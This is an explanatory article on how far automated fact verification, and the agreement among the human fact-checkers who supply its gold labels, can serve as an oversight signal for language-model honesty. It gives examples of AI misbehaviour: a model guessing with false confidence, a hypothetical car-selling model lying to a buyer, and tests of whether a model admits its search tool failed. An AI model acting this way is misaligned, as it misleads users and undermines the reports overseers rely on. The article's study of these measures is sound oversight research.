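# How Reliable Is Automated Fact Verification as an Oversight Signal for Model Honesty?

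## What automated fact verification does, and what honesty means

Automated fact verification is the use of software to judge whether statements are true. The field is modeled on journalism, where professional fact-checkers pick a doubtful public claim, gather evidence and publish a ruling. Developers now also use it to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can write a page of factual statements in seconds that a person may need an hour to check, so developers use other models to check the statements and count how often the first model is wrong.

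Such a count is an oversight signal, a measurement of a model's behaviour that people use to evaluate, train or correct the model. Developers often treat it as a measure of honesty. Whether they should depends on how good the checking is and on what honesty means, because a speaker can be wrong without being dishonest.

### From an answer to a score

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, includes the instructions for one such check and a short worked example. In the example, a user asks who Barack Obama is. The model replies that he is an American politician and attorney who was the 44th president, from 2009 to 2017. In a second sentence, it adds that he is a Democrat and was the first African American president.

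A second model, OpenAI's o3, reads the reply and lists its factual claims. The two sentences contain six: Obama is an American politician; he is an attorney; he was the 44th president; he was president from 2009 to 2017; he is a member of the Democratic Party; he was the first African American president. Each is an atomic claim, a short statement extracted from a longer answer that a checker can look up on its own, so o3 must also replace every "he" with a name. Real answers are longer, and o3 is warned that there may be up to 100 claims.

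The claims then go in batches of ten to another instance of o3 that can browse the web. It can run up to three searches per claim, and it marks each claim true, false or unsure and lists the pages it relied on. A system that does this is called a verifier. It takes a claim, usually retrieves evidence, and returns a verdict. Verdict names differ between systems, but a fairly full set is supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence.

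The last step is to score the answer. The simplest score is factual precision, the share of the answer's checked claims that the verifier judges supported. *FactBench* (2024) reports that FActScore, one of the best-known methods, computes this share using Wikipedia as its source. A successor called SAFE sends each claim to Google Search instead. The Obama answer should score six out of six. If the model had said the presidency ended in 2016, the fourth claim would fail and the score would drop to five out of six, or about 0.83.

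Scores for whole models are averages of this kind over many answers. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 release, covers prompts typical of real ChatGPT use. A grading model with web access found errors in 4.5 percent of the claims made by gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, and in 12.7 percent of those made by o3. It found at least one major error in 4.8 percent of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 22.0 percent of o3's. The chart also reports the number of correct claims per response, which was 7.2 for gpt-5-thinking and 7.7 for o3. This count is useful because a model can lower its error rate by making fewer claims.

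A developer can use the score only to evaluate a model or also to train it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way to reduce sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them, using a score for each response as the reward. A factuality reward is computed from a verifier's verdicts, so a mistaken verdict affects what the model learns as well as its measured accuracy.

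The usual way to test a verifier is to compare its verdicts with human verdicts that are treated as correct, called gold labels. For the grader behind its ChatGPT figures, OpenAI had people judge the claims independently and found that they agreed with the grader 75 percent of the time. Staff then inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people had. If they were right, some of the gold labels were wrong, and the 75 percent figure understates the grader's accuracy. But their conclusion rests on another round of human judgement, which could also contain errors.

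### Truthful and honest

Everyday speech uses "truthful" and "honest" almost interchangeably. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, pull them apart. A truthful system's statements match the world. An honest system's statements match its own beliefs. They add a third property, being undeluded, for a system whose beliefs match the world. With S standing for any statement, the strictest versions are:

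$$\text{Truthful}: \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

$$\text{Honest}: \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

$$\text{Undeluded}: \forall S\,(\text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

An honest system is truthful if all its beliefs are true, but an honest system with false beliefs can say false things. For example, a model whose training data stop in 2021 might tell a user in 2023 that Elizabeth II is the British monarch. The statement is false because she died in September 2022, but it is honest because nothing the model learned contradicted it.

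Conversely, a model can be dishonest while saying something true. Suppose a model sells used cars for a dealer. It has a repair record that shows a car was in a crash, believes the record, and tells a buyer that the car has never been in one. But the dealer filed the record under the wrong car, so the statement is true even though the model believed it was false. A verifier with good evidence would refute the sentence about the Queen and support the sentence about the car, and anyone who read those verdicts as findings about honesty would get both cases wrong.

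Honesty also covers how sure a speaker sounds. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a model that does not know someone's birthday but answers "September 10" anyway. The guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. When it is right, the verifier supports the claim, even though the model conveyed a certainty it did not have. The honest response was abstention, which means declining to answer, or to give a verdict, because the evidence or knowledge is insufficient. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini abstained on 1 percent of questions, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 percent, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong. Although o4-mini was slightly more accurate, gpt-5-thinking-mini appears far more honest about what it does not know. This is an inference, since a model could learn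 that declining is safe without tracking what it knows.

Definitions of truthfulness and honesty vary. In its published account of the character it wants its Claude models to have, Anthropic calls Claude "truthful" when it sincerely asserts only what it believes to be true, which Evans and colleagues call honesty. Anthropic also asks for calibration, meaning confidence that fits the evidence, and counts technically true statements, selective emphasis and misleading implication among the ways to deceive. A verifier can miss these kinds of deception because it checks an answer claim by claim, and an answer can mislead even when every claim in it is correct.

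Evans and colleagues argue that truth is easier to check than honesty, which is a reason to check it even when honesty is the concern. Testing honesty requires knowing what the system believes, and it is unclear what beliefs, if any, a language model has. A developer who wanted a model free to lie could build one whose workings nobody can interpret. A rule against dishonesty alone could also backfire, because a system that benefits from a falsehood could comply by coming to believe it. Checking truth avoids these problems because it requires evaluating only the statement.

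Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, are less pessimistic about identifying beliefs. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, and they call a statement that contradicts it a lie if the model intends the listener to accept that statement. This gives researchers something to measure, but it is a rather thin notion of belief. The method also needs at least two sets of questions, whereas a verifier needs only one answer.

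Proponents of checking truth concede that their approach also has a weakness, because nobody has a full list of what is true. Evans and colleagues therefore settle for a standard against "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. This is sensible, but it depends on whoever decides what is likely to be false. If competent judges disagree, checking truth loses some of its advantage over checking belief.

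### Reliability and validity

Questions of reliability and validity apply to every stage of the process. A verdict is reliable if another competent judge would give the same one, and valid if it measures what its users want it to measure.

An automated verifier can fail for mundane reasons. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case in which SAFE checked the claim that Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. Several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support the claim, but SAFE received only the short snippets that Google displays under each search result. The snippets did not mention the plays clearly, so SAFE labeled the claim unsupported. This is a false flag, a true claim that the verifier marks as false or, as here, unsupported.

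The used car example shows that a fact check can be reliable without being a valid measure of honesty. Every competent checker who traced the car's history would support the statement, but their agreement would reveal nothing about the model's honesty. Ren and colleagues argue that many tests that claim to measure honesty measure accuracy, so a model that knows more looks more honest. Recent evaluations partly address this problem by measuring the two separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers factual errors and deception in different sections. The section on factual errors describes a test that reruns conversations in which users had reported a mistake, then counts how often the model makes any error and how often it repeats the reported one. The section on deception includes tests such as whether a model admits in its final message that its search tool was unavailable.

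Reliability still comes first in one respect. If the verdict on a claim depends on who judges it, the resulting score partly measures the choice of judge, which makes it hard to tell what else it measures. A single stage can also have one of the two properties without the other. Two extraction programs might be reliable, splitting the Obama answer into the same six claims every time, and still both miss a misleading omission.

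### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually estimate reliability by having two or more people, or a person and a verifier, label the same claims. The obvious statistic, the percentage of claims on which they agree, is flawed because two checkers who pay no attention to the claims will still agree on some of them, and on many if both favour one label.

Chance-corrected agreement removes that part. The general formula, given among others by Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, is

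$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. The result, kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

Suppose two checkers label 100 claims true or false and agree on 70. If each labels half the claims false, then by chance both would say "false" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the claims and "true" on another 0.25. Expected agreement is 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. If each instead labels 80 percent of the claims false, expected agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06.

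| | Each calls 50% false | Each calls 80% false |
|---|---|---|
| Both say false | 35 | 65 |
| Both say true | 35 | 5 |
| They disagree | 30 | 30 |
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.06 |

The counts help explain the collapse. In the right-hand column, the first checker labels 20 claims true, and the second agrees on 5 of them. A second checker that assigned labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 4. Nearly all the apparent agreement comes from both checkers labeling most claims false.

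Datasets in this field usually have unbalanced labels. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang et al., 2023) uses 20,871 claims with rulings from certified fact-checking organisations. Of these, 60 percent were ruled false, 8 percent true, and 32 percent something else, such as a mixture or satire. Among the claims ruled either true or false, 88 percent were false. Two people who labelled those claims at random, each marking 88 percent false, would agree on about 79 percent of them. The smallest model in the study labelled 95 percent of the true claims false and was still right about 85 percent of the time overall.

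A raw agreement percentage means little without knowing what share of the claims each side called false. OpenAI's grader and its human judges agreed 75 percent of the time, which would be a kappa of 0.50 if both had called half the claims false, but about 0.22 if both had called a fifth of them false. The system card does not give these shares.

Kappas from different studies are not directly comparable either, partly because chance agreement has several definitions. Cohen's kappa, used above, takes each checker's own rate of saying "false". Another version assumes that both checkers toss a fair coin, and it would give 0.40 in both columns of the table. A third averages the two checkers' rates. The choice matters a great deal when labels are lopsided, but very little in the worked example of Vanbelle and colleagues, where two obstetricians agree on 17 of 20 fetal heart recordings and the three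 versions give 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Krippendorff's alpha uses the averaging version with a correction for small samples, and Fleiss' kappa extends that version to more than two raters. With several raters, researchers must also choose whether to average agreement over all pairs or require unanimity.

Kappa also depends on the number of labels. Two checkers who are each right 85 percent of the time, with mistakes falling at random, reach a kappa of 0.49 with two equally common labels and 0.60 with three, although their accuracy is the same. For the same reason, the textbook bands that label ranges of kappa "moderate" or "substantial" are conventions. Two kappas can be safely compared only when the claims, labels and formula are much the same.

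### Four kinds of claim

A low kappa also doesn't show why the checkers disagreed. They may have been careless, or the claims may be ones on which careful people disagree. It helps to sort claims into four kinds.

Some factual claims are settled, such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany." The evidence is public and one-sided, so if two checkers disagree, one of them has made a mistake. Other claims, such as "COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory," are disputed: they have a true answer, but informed people disagree about it given the available evidence. Bashlovkina and colleagues draw this distinction using questions about the same two topics. For disputed claims, they propose measuring whether a model agrees with trusted publishers because, they say, establishing the truth itself may be impractical or impossible.

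Their example of an unclearly worded claim is "Both female Prime Ministers have been Conservatives". It was true of the United Kingdom in 2019 but false by 2023, after a third woman had held the office, and it has never been true of New Zealand. Two checkers who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether the claim is true. Adding a date and a country to the claim would settle that disagreement, but rewording would not settle the one about the laboratory leak.

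Checkers might agree on Obama's entire record and still disagree about an evaluative claim such as "Obama was a good president", because they weigh parts of the record differently. Some pipelines try to remove such claims before checking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a modified version of SAFE in which a model first decides whether a Google search could verify each statement or whether it is subjective, such as a personal opinion, and passes on only the verifiable ones. This filtering is itself a judgement, and many sentences mix factual and evaluative claims. For example, "Obama's health reform was a costly failure" makes a claim about how much the reform cost and also judges it a failure.

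A claim is contested if competent, informed judges who have seen the evidence still disagree about it. This includes disputed factual claims and many evaluative ones. It usually excludes unclear claims once someone has supplied the missing detail. Whether a claim is contested can also change over time. For example, whether a given treatment cured COVID-19 was controversial in 2020 but much less so a few years later.

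Verdict labels often blur these differences. OpenAI instructed o3 to use "unsure" for any claim whose correctness it could not confidently determine, for example because the claim was ambiguous or the evidence was inconclusive. An ambiguous claim needs clearer wording, but inconclusive evidence may mean finding better evidence or accepting that no verdict is available yet.

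## How far professional fact-checkers agree on ratings

Researchers often take gold labels from professional fact-checkers, as Bashlovkina and colleagues did. The more often two fact-checkers would rate the same claim differently, the more it matters whose rulings the researchers collect.

Four studies have measured how often professional fact-checkers agree on ratings. Their main results range from poor agreement to a single real conflict among 749 claims, and most of the difference comes from how the researchers counted agreement.

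### PolitiFact and the Washington Post

Two of the most prominent US political fact-checkers use different scales. PolitiFact has six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False, and Pants on Fire, which it reserves for false claims that are also ridiculous. The Washington Post's Fact Checker column gives one Pinocchio for a shading of the facts, up to four for a "whopper", and a Geppetto Checkmark for a true statement.

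Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact's and the Post's ratings of statements by candidates in the run-up to the 2016 US election. According to the counts in the reference article *Fact checking*, Lim started with 1,178 checks by PolitiFact and 325 by the Post, and found only 77 statements that both had checked. The outlets gave the same rating to 49 of these (64 percent), close ratings to 22, and clearly different ratings to six. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements rated Half True or Mostly False. Lim suggests that politicians deliberately word some claims ambiguously, which makes those claims hard to rate. Agreement would be somewhat lower in the middle of the scale anyway, because a second rating can differ from Half True in either direction but from True in only one.

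A 2017 draft of the study drew headlines such as "Study Shows Fact-Checkers Are Bad at Their Jobs." In the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2017), Lim reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 and called it much lower than social scientists accept when people label data. According to the draft, 14 of 70 statements received completely opposite ratings. But the journalism institute Poynter (2017) checked the tables and found no statement that one outlet had rated entirely true and the other entirely false.

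The "opposites" came from the way Lim converted the ratings. Lim put both scales on five points, then divided each into true and false, counting Half True and Two Pinocchios as true and Mostly False and Three Pinocchios as false. Seven of the conflicts were between neighbouring ratings that this division separated. In four of them, PolitiFact said Mostly False and the Post gave Two Pinocchios. In the other three, PolitiFact said Half True and the Post gave Three.

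There is no agreed way to match the two scales. PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, told Poynter that Two Pinocchios could correspond to either Half True or Mostly False, which would turn four of the conflicts into agreements. Glenn Kessler of the Post called the line between Two and Three Pinocchios fuzzy. The kappa of 0.52 also depends on how the scales are matched. Unweighted Cohen's kappa counts a one-step difference as complete disagreement.

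### Statements by Donald Trump

The Washington Post tried to log every false or misleading claim Donald Trump made during his first presidency, and its database grew to 30,573 statements. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, searched the database for the 513 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse, and found about three quarters of them.

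PolitiFact's and the Washington Post's ratings of 109 statements had a correlation of 0.45, where 1 would mean that the ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Most discrepancies were of one step, and only six were of two. The outlets agreed almost perfectly about the claims that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but the Post's Pinocchio ratings looked random for the claims that PolitiFact rated Half True. For example, the Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim that he had won awards on environmental protection. PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had once received a personal award for donating land in New York State.

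Markowitz and colleagues report almost complete agreement on the simpler question of whether a statement was true or false. This result is hard to interpret because the database contained only statements to which the Post had given at least two Pinocchios. If PolitiFact had called a statement False and the Post had found it true, the statement would have been missing from the database, just like one the Post never checked.

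The researchers also ran one test in the other direction, searching the Post's database for the exact wording of 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True. They found one of the statements there. This is fairly reassuring, since the Post was trying to cover everything Trump said, although an exact search would miss the same claim in different words.

The lack of true statements probably also makes agreement on degree look worse than it is. Correlations tend to shrink when one end of a scale is missing, and plainly true statements are among those the outlets would most easily have agreed on.

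Two smaller checks support the result. In a random sample of 100 PolitiFact statements about or by Trump, Snopes had checked 8 and FactCheck.org had checked 21, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact about whether a statement was true. The four researchers also rechecked ten statements without looking at any published fact check, and were unanimous on eight. On each of the other two, one researcher believed the statement was false but thought the evidence was too ambiguous to say so.

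### Snopes and PolitiFact

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, collected every fact check that Snopes and PolitiFact published between January 2016 and August 2022, more than 22,000. They paired claims that shared enough distinctive words, using a program they had tuned on pairs that Lim matched by hand. Snopes rates claims on a five-point scale from True to False and also uses special labels such as Miscaptioned, Scam and Satire.

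The program matched 749 Snopes claims with PolitiFact claims. After the researchers merged Pants on Fire with False, the two outlets' ratings agreed for 521 of the pairs, or 70 percent. The researchers then read the other 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed.

In 98 pairs, the ratings differed because Snopes has more labels. In another 57, the program had paired claims that were not the same. For example, Snopes had rated True the claim that five people died during the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, and PolitiFact had rated False the claim that only one person did, so the two outlets agreed. Another 13 pairs differed because the outlets rated the claim at different times. On April 9, 2021, Snopes rated as Unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack, and PolitiFact rated it False three days later.

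Lee and colleagues attribute 59 of the differences to "focus", and these are harder to dismiss. One concerned a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21 percent pay raise in 2022. Both outlets found that salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because a spending bill had increased the budgets for lawmakers' offices. The outlets disagreed about how much credit to give a false claim for being close to a true one.

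Only one pair counted as a contradiction. Ben Carson, a former presidential candidate, wrote in a 2014 column that anyone involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both rated a later claim that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to refer to illegal immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought it could include any American and rated it Mostly False.

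Lee and colleagues conclude from this that agreement is high. On a stricter count, which drops the 57 mismatched pairs but still treats the 98 differences in labels as agreement, 619 of the remaining 692 pairs agree, or 89 percent. In the other 73, the two outlets gave different verdicts on essentially the same claim. Even this count may overstate agreement, because the researchers reread only the pairs with different ratings, and some pairs with identical ratings may also be mismatched. They also don't report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The two outlets would often agree by chance, because both rate most of the claims they check False or Mostly False.

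### Three fact-checkers and the same 207 articles

The studies of published ratings can only use claims that two outlets both chose to check. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) avoided this limit by hiring three experienced freelance fact-checkers and giving them all the same 207 news articles. Facebook supplied the articles, which its software had selected because they were widely shared, looked likely to be false, or dealt with civic or health topics.

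The fact-checkers practised on 20 of the articles and received feedback. When the fact-checkers disagreed, Allen and colleagues discussed the cases with them and found "real, reasoned disagreements" rather than carelessness. The fact-checkers then worked alone for up to half an hour on each article and labelled it true, misleading, false or "can't tell".

All three fact-checkers chose the same label for 49.3 percent of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42.0 percent, and each chose a different label for the remaining 8.7 percent. On average, a pair of fact-checkers agreed on about 63 percent of the articles, which includes all the unanimous ones and a third of those with a two-to-one split (0.493 + 0.420/3). Fleiss' kappa was 0.38, which implies that chance alone would produce agreement on about 41 percent.

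The fact-checkers also scored each article's accuracy on several related questions, and Allen and colleagues averaged each fact-checker's answers into a single score per article. The average correlation between fact-checkers on these scores was 0.62 overall, 0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones. Four journalists who later rated the same articles agreed slightly more, with an average correlation of 0.67. The average scores of the two panels had a correlation of 0.81, higher than the typical figure for two individuals, as one would expect if part of the disagreement comes from individual quirks that cancel out when scores are averaged.

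Ordinary readers also had more trouble with the articles that divided the fact-checkers. Allen and colleagues asked 1,128 Americans to rate the headlines and opening sentences, then averaged the ratings of groups of 26 readers. They counted an article as true if most of the fact-checkers had rated it true. A true article got a higher average rating than one from the rest at least 90 percent of the time when the fact-checkers had been unanimous, but only 74 to 78 percent of the time when they had been divided. The divided articles may have been harder to judge, but a majority label is also more likely to be wrong when fact-checkers disagree, which would lower the readers' score even if they judged well.

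Allen and colleagues warn against using one fact-checker's ratings as the truth when training a machine-learning model. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) had six professional fact-checkers rate each new article and used the most common verdict. Using a panel reduces any one person's influence, but the resulting label doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous or close.

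### Why the results range so widely

The share of identical ratings is similar wherever the researchers report enough to calculate it.

| Study | Raters | Items | Identical ratings | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim | PolitiFact and the Post | 77 statements | 64% | 92% identical or close |
| Markowitz and colleagues | PolitiFact and the Post | 109 Trump statements | not reported | correlation of 0.45 |
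| Lee and colleagues | Snopes and PolitiFact | 749 claims | 70% | one contradiction after review |
| Allen and colleagues | three individuals | 207 articles | 63% for an average pair | Fleiss' kappa of 0.38 |

The scales and claims differ, so the closeness of 63, 64 and 70 percent is partly luck. Still, it suggests that whether fact-checkers are seen as consistent depends heavily on how researchers treat the remaining third. Graves and Amazeen (2019), in *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism*, similarly attribute the conflicting conclusions in this literature to the choice of claims and the methods for converting one rating system into another.

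Merging ratings can raise or lower measured agreement. Lim split the scale in the middle, which turned small differences into opposite ratings. Michelle Amazeen, a scholar of mass communication, found high consistency in fact checks of television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 US elections. But Poynter notes that she treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same, because One Pinocchio does not reliably correspond to Mostly True or to any other PolitiFact rating. In the comparison of Snopes and PolitiFact, merging True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False raised agreement only from 521 pairs to 556, because many of the differences involved special labels or mixed ratings.

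Matching claims also requires judgement. Two people searched the Post's database for PolitiFact's Trump statements and did not always agree on whether a statement was there. Their Krippendorff's alpha for this step, which came before any assessment of whether the statements were true, was 0.80, which is good but well short of perfect.

Agreement also varies with the topic. Lee and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Morgan Marietta and two co-authors of how PolitiFact, the Post and FactCheck.org handled three disputed subjects. The outlets agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. Only PolitiFact had checked claims about the influence of racism. The evidence on whether the climate is changing is one-sided, while the effects of debt depend on economic forecasts and on which costs one considers important.

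Finally, comparisons of outlets use only published ratings, so they miss any claim that an outlet dropped because it could not resolve it. The three freelancers had to label every article they received, with "can't tell" as the only alternative to a verdict. This difference alone could lower their agreement, even if they were as competent as the staff of PolitiFact or Snopes.

### How fact-checkers reach a verdict

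Interviews help explain why fact-checkers who agree on the evidence may still choose different ratings. In *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents. They could describe in detail how they searched for evidence, but several found it much harder to explain how they got from evidence to verdict, and spoke of instinct or years of experience. When pressed, they pointed to the evidence as the basis for the decision.

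A published explanation may not show how the fact-checker reached the verdict. Fact-checkers try to include enough links and steps for a reader to repeat the check, but they told Warren and colleagues that they leave out many steps of their research, which can be chaotic. They write a clear argument for the verdict after reaching it. A reader can use this argument to test whether the evidence supports the verdict, which is the more important question, but may not learn how close the fact-checker came to choosing a different one.

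Fact-checking organisations usually decide ratings as a group. At one Polish organisation, the whole team has to agree before an article appears. A fact-checker there said that this reduces the risk of bias because team members have different points of view. Similarly, at PolitiFact, the writer recommends a rating to a panel of at least three editors, according to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact checking*. Published ratings are therefore closer to the average of a panel than to one person's opinion, which is another reason to expect two outlets to agree more often than two freelancers. The procedure also hides disagreement, because the public sees only the final rating even if the panel was divided between Half True and Mostly False.

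Interviewees also said that half-true claims, in the middle of the scale, need more context and a longer explanation than false ones, because the fact-checker has to show what is right in the claim, what is missing, and how much the omission matters. Some outlets, including Full Fact in Britain and Pagella Politica in Italy, avoid a single rating and publish a verdict of one or more sentences, which can state which part of a claim is true. These verdicts lose less information than a single rating, but they are harder to count, and a researcher who wanted gold labels would have to convert them into categories.

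Fact-checkers also treat missing evidence differently. Three of the interviewees had abandoned claims because they could not find enough information. Others thought an "unproven" verdict was worth publishing because readers benefit from learning that a popular belief has no good data behind it. Two equally careful outlets could therefore look at the same claim and evidence, and only one would publish a rating.

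### The dispute over method

Uscinski and Butler (2013) argue in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* that fact-checkers have a more basic problem than inconsistent scales: they lack a sound method for judging the kind of claims politicians make. Uscinski and Butler object to treating a statement that contains several facts as if it contained one, and to rating predictions before the outcome is known. They think both practices assume that facts are unambiguous and so leave no room for genuine political debate. A fact-checker who assumes this will tend to treat a politician's different interpretation of the evidence as a lie.

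In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that Uscinski and Butler had chosen their examples badly. Some came from organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently, so the examples could not discredit those that did. She also faulted them for generalising from anecdotes without measuring how common the bad practices were. Her own evidence came from the study of political advertisements, where different fact-checkers usually agreed, which would be surprising if their judgements were arbitrary.

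Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that agreement cannot establish accuracy, because fact-checkers who share a political outlook would agree even if they were wrong. He added that Amazeen had overlooked the difference between verifiable facts and claims that fact-checkers cannot verify, such as predictions, or that are open to argument, such as explanations of what caused a recession.

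Uscinski is right about the logic, but shared bias is only one possible explanation, and some evidence from Allen and colleagues suggests it is not the whole explanation. Among their ordinary readers, Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more often than Republicans did, which could reflect either a liberal bias shared by the fact-checkers or a difference in accuracy between the two groups of readers. But within each party, people who knew more about politics, or who did better on a test of careful reasoning, also agreed with the fact-checkers more often. If the ratings mainly expressed liberal opinion, it is hard to see why better-informed Republicans would be more likely to share them.

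The objection to bundled facts is somewhat weaker for automated systems, because a verifier can split an answer into atomic claims and rate each one separately. The objection to predictions and causal claims applies to software as much as to journalists. "The tax cut caused the recovery" is already a single claim, and splitting it further would not make it easier to verify.

*Anatomy of a fact check*, an ethnographic study of fact-checkers at work, partly defends their method. It argues that fact-checkers often cannot directly compare a claim with reality, so they rely on whether the available facts fit together. Scientists and historians often do the same, and this is sensible when no single document is decisive. But sources can be consistent with one another and still be wrong, especially if they all draw on the same original error.

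### What agreement can establish

Fact-checkers agree most on outright falsehoods and on whether a claim is broadly true or false when both consider it ratable. They agree less on degrees of falsehood, political articles, and claims in the middle of the scale. Many differences in the middle arise because a claim is ambiguous or because two people weigh the true part differently, rather than because they dispute what happened. A verifier's rating of such a claim can therefore differ from a fact-checker's without any factual mistake.

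Disagreement puts an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose that each of the 207 articles had exactly one correct label. At best, all three fact-checkers were right about the unanimous articles, two of three were right where they split two to one, and one of three was right where they all differed. Their average accuracy could then be no higher than

$$0.493 + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.420) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.087) \approx 0.80$$

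The same limit applies when researchers test a verifier against these fact-checkers. Even a verifier that always gave the correct label would match a randomly chosen fact-checker on at most 80 percent of the articles, and the rest would count as errors.

Agreement between fact-checkers does not guarantee that they are right. Two checkers who each rate 80 percent of true-or-false claims correctly, and whose mistakes are independent, will agree on 68 percent of claims, because they will both be right on 64 percent and both wrong on 4 percent. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on every claim and still be wrong about one in five.

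Real fact-checkers fall between these cases, because their work is only partly independent. Graves and Amazeen note that fact-checking organisations around the world rely on similar methods and on recognised authorities, usually official or academic sources. This is good practice because such sources are more often right than the alternatives, but an error in an official statistic can reach every outlet that uses it. Fact-checkers also read one another's work. When PolitiFact rated the claim about DMX False, its article cited the earlier check by Snopes.

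## Which claims get checked

Before fact-checkers rate any claims, they select which ones to check, and they often select different ones. This step is called claim selection. Researchers who collect gold labels from fact-checkers get labels only for the claims those fact-checkers selected. A program that checks a model's answer also selects which claims in the answer to check.

### How often fact-checkers pick the same claim

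Lim found that PolitiFact and the Washington Post overlapped on only about one statement in ten in the run-up to the 2016 US election. The 77 shared statements made up 24 percent of the Post's checks but less than 7 percent of PolitiFact's, because PolitiFact had checked over three times as many statements. Snopes and PolitiFact overlap even less. Lee and colleagues could match only about 6.5 percent of the two sites' articles, partly because Snopes covers many subjects besides politics.

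The Post's log of Trump's claims allows a better comparison, because the Post meant it to be complete. But it lacked 22.6 percent of the statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse. Markowitz and colleagues call this gap selection disagreement. The Post may have checked some of these statements but judged them not misleading enough for the log. That would help explain why 35 percent of the Half True statements were missing, compared with about 20 percent of those rated worse.

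Organisations that fact-check a televised debate all choose from the same statements. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (Allein and Moens, 2020) describes a dataset that combines transcripts of four debates from the 2016 campaign with the checks published by nine organisations. Of 880 sentences, only one was picked by all nine organisations, 12 were picked by seven, and 97 were picked by four. Two organisations that checked the same claim in neighbouring sentences would appear to disagree, but this can hardly explain why all nine agreed on only one sentence.

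Fact-checkers also face far more claims than they can check. Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* reports that local and state outlets verified a little over 1,300 claims between January and Election Day in 2022 and left thousands unchecked.

### What makes a claim worth checking

Fact-checkers' published criteria for choosing claims are doubt, reach, harm and checkability. PolitiFact looks for significant statements that contain a verifiable fact, sound wrong or misleading, are likely to be repeated by others, and would make an ordinary person wonder whether they are true. Snopes chooses claims based on what its readers search for and send in. Full Fact picks topics of national interest on which reference sources exist and its staff have expertise. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) report in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation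 of Factual Claims* that harm appears more often in research on automatic claim selection, and they consider the very concept of a "check-worthy" claim subjective.

Whether a statement sounds wrong depends on what the listener already believes, and a plausible falsehood may not sound wrong to anyone. Allein and Moens quote a passage from the 2016 vice-presidential debate in which Mike Pence made several claims about budgets, taxes and unemployment in Indiana and Virginia. FactCheck.org marked some of them for checking but not others that look much the same.

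Researchers have nevertheless trained programs to imitate these choices. One dataset that Allein and Moens examined labels a sentence worth checking if FactCheck.org published a check of it, as it did for 282 of the 8,946 sentences. But FactCheck.org first asks the speaker for evidence, and publishes nothing if the evidence is good. A sentence that its staff doubted and found true therefore gets the same label as a sentence nobody doubted. A program trained on these labels learns partly to predict which claims are false, before anyone has looked for evidence.

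Programs that look for claims to check have been of limited use to journalists. Juneja and Mitra interviewed 26 people from 16 fact-checking teams for *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022). A fact-checking editor at the Washington Post said that one automatic alert service had helped find something to check maybe ten times in several years.

### Why published verdicts are mostly negative

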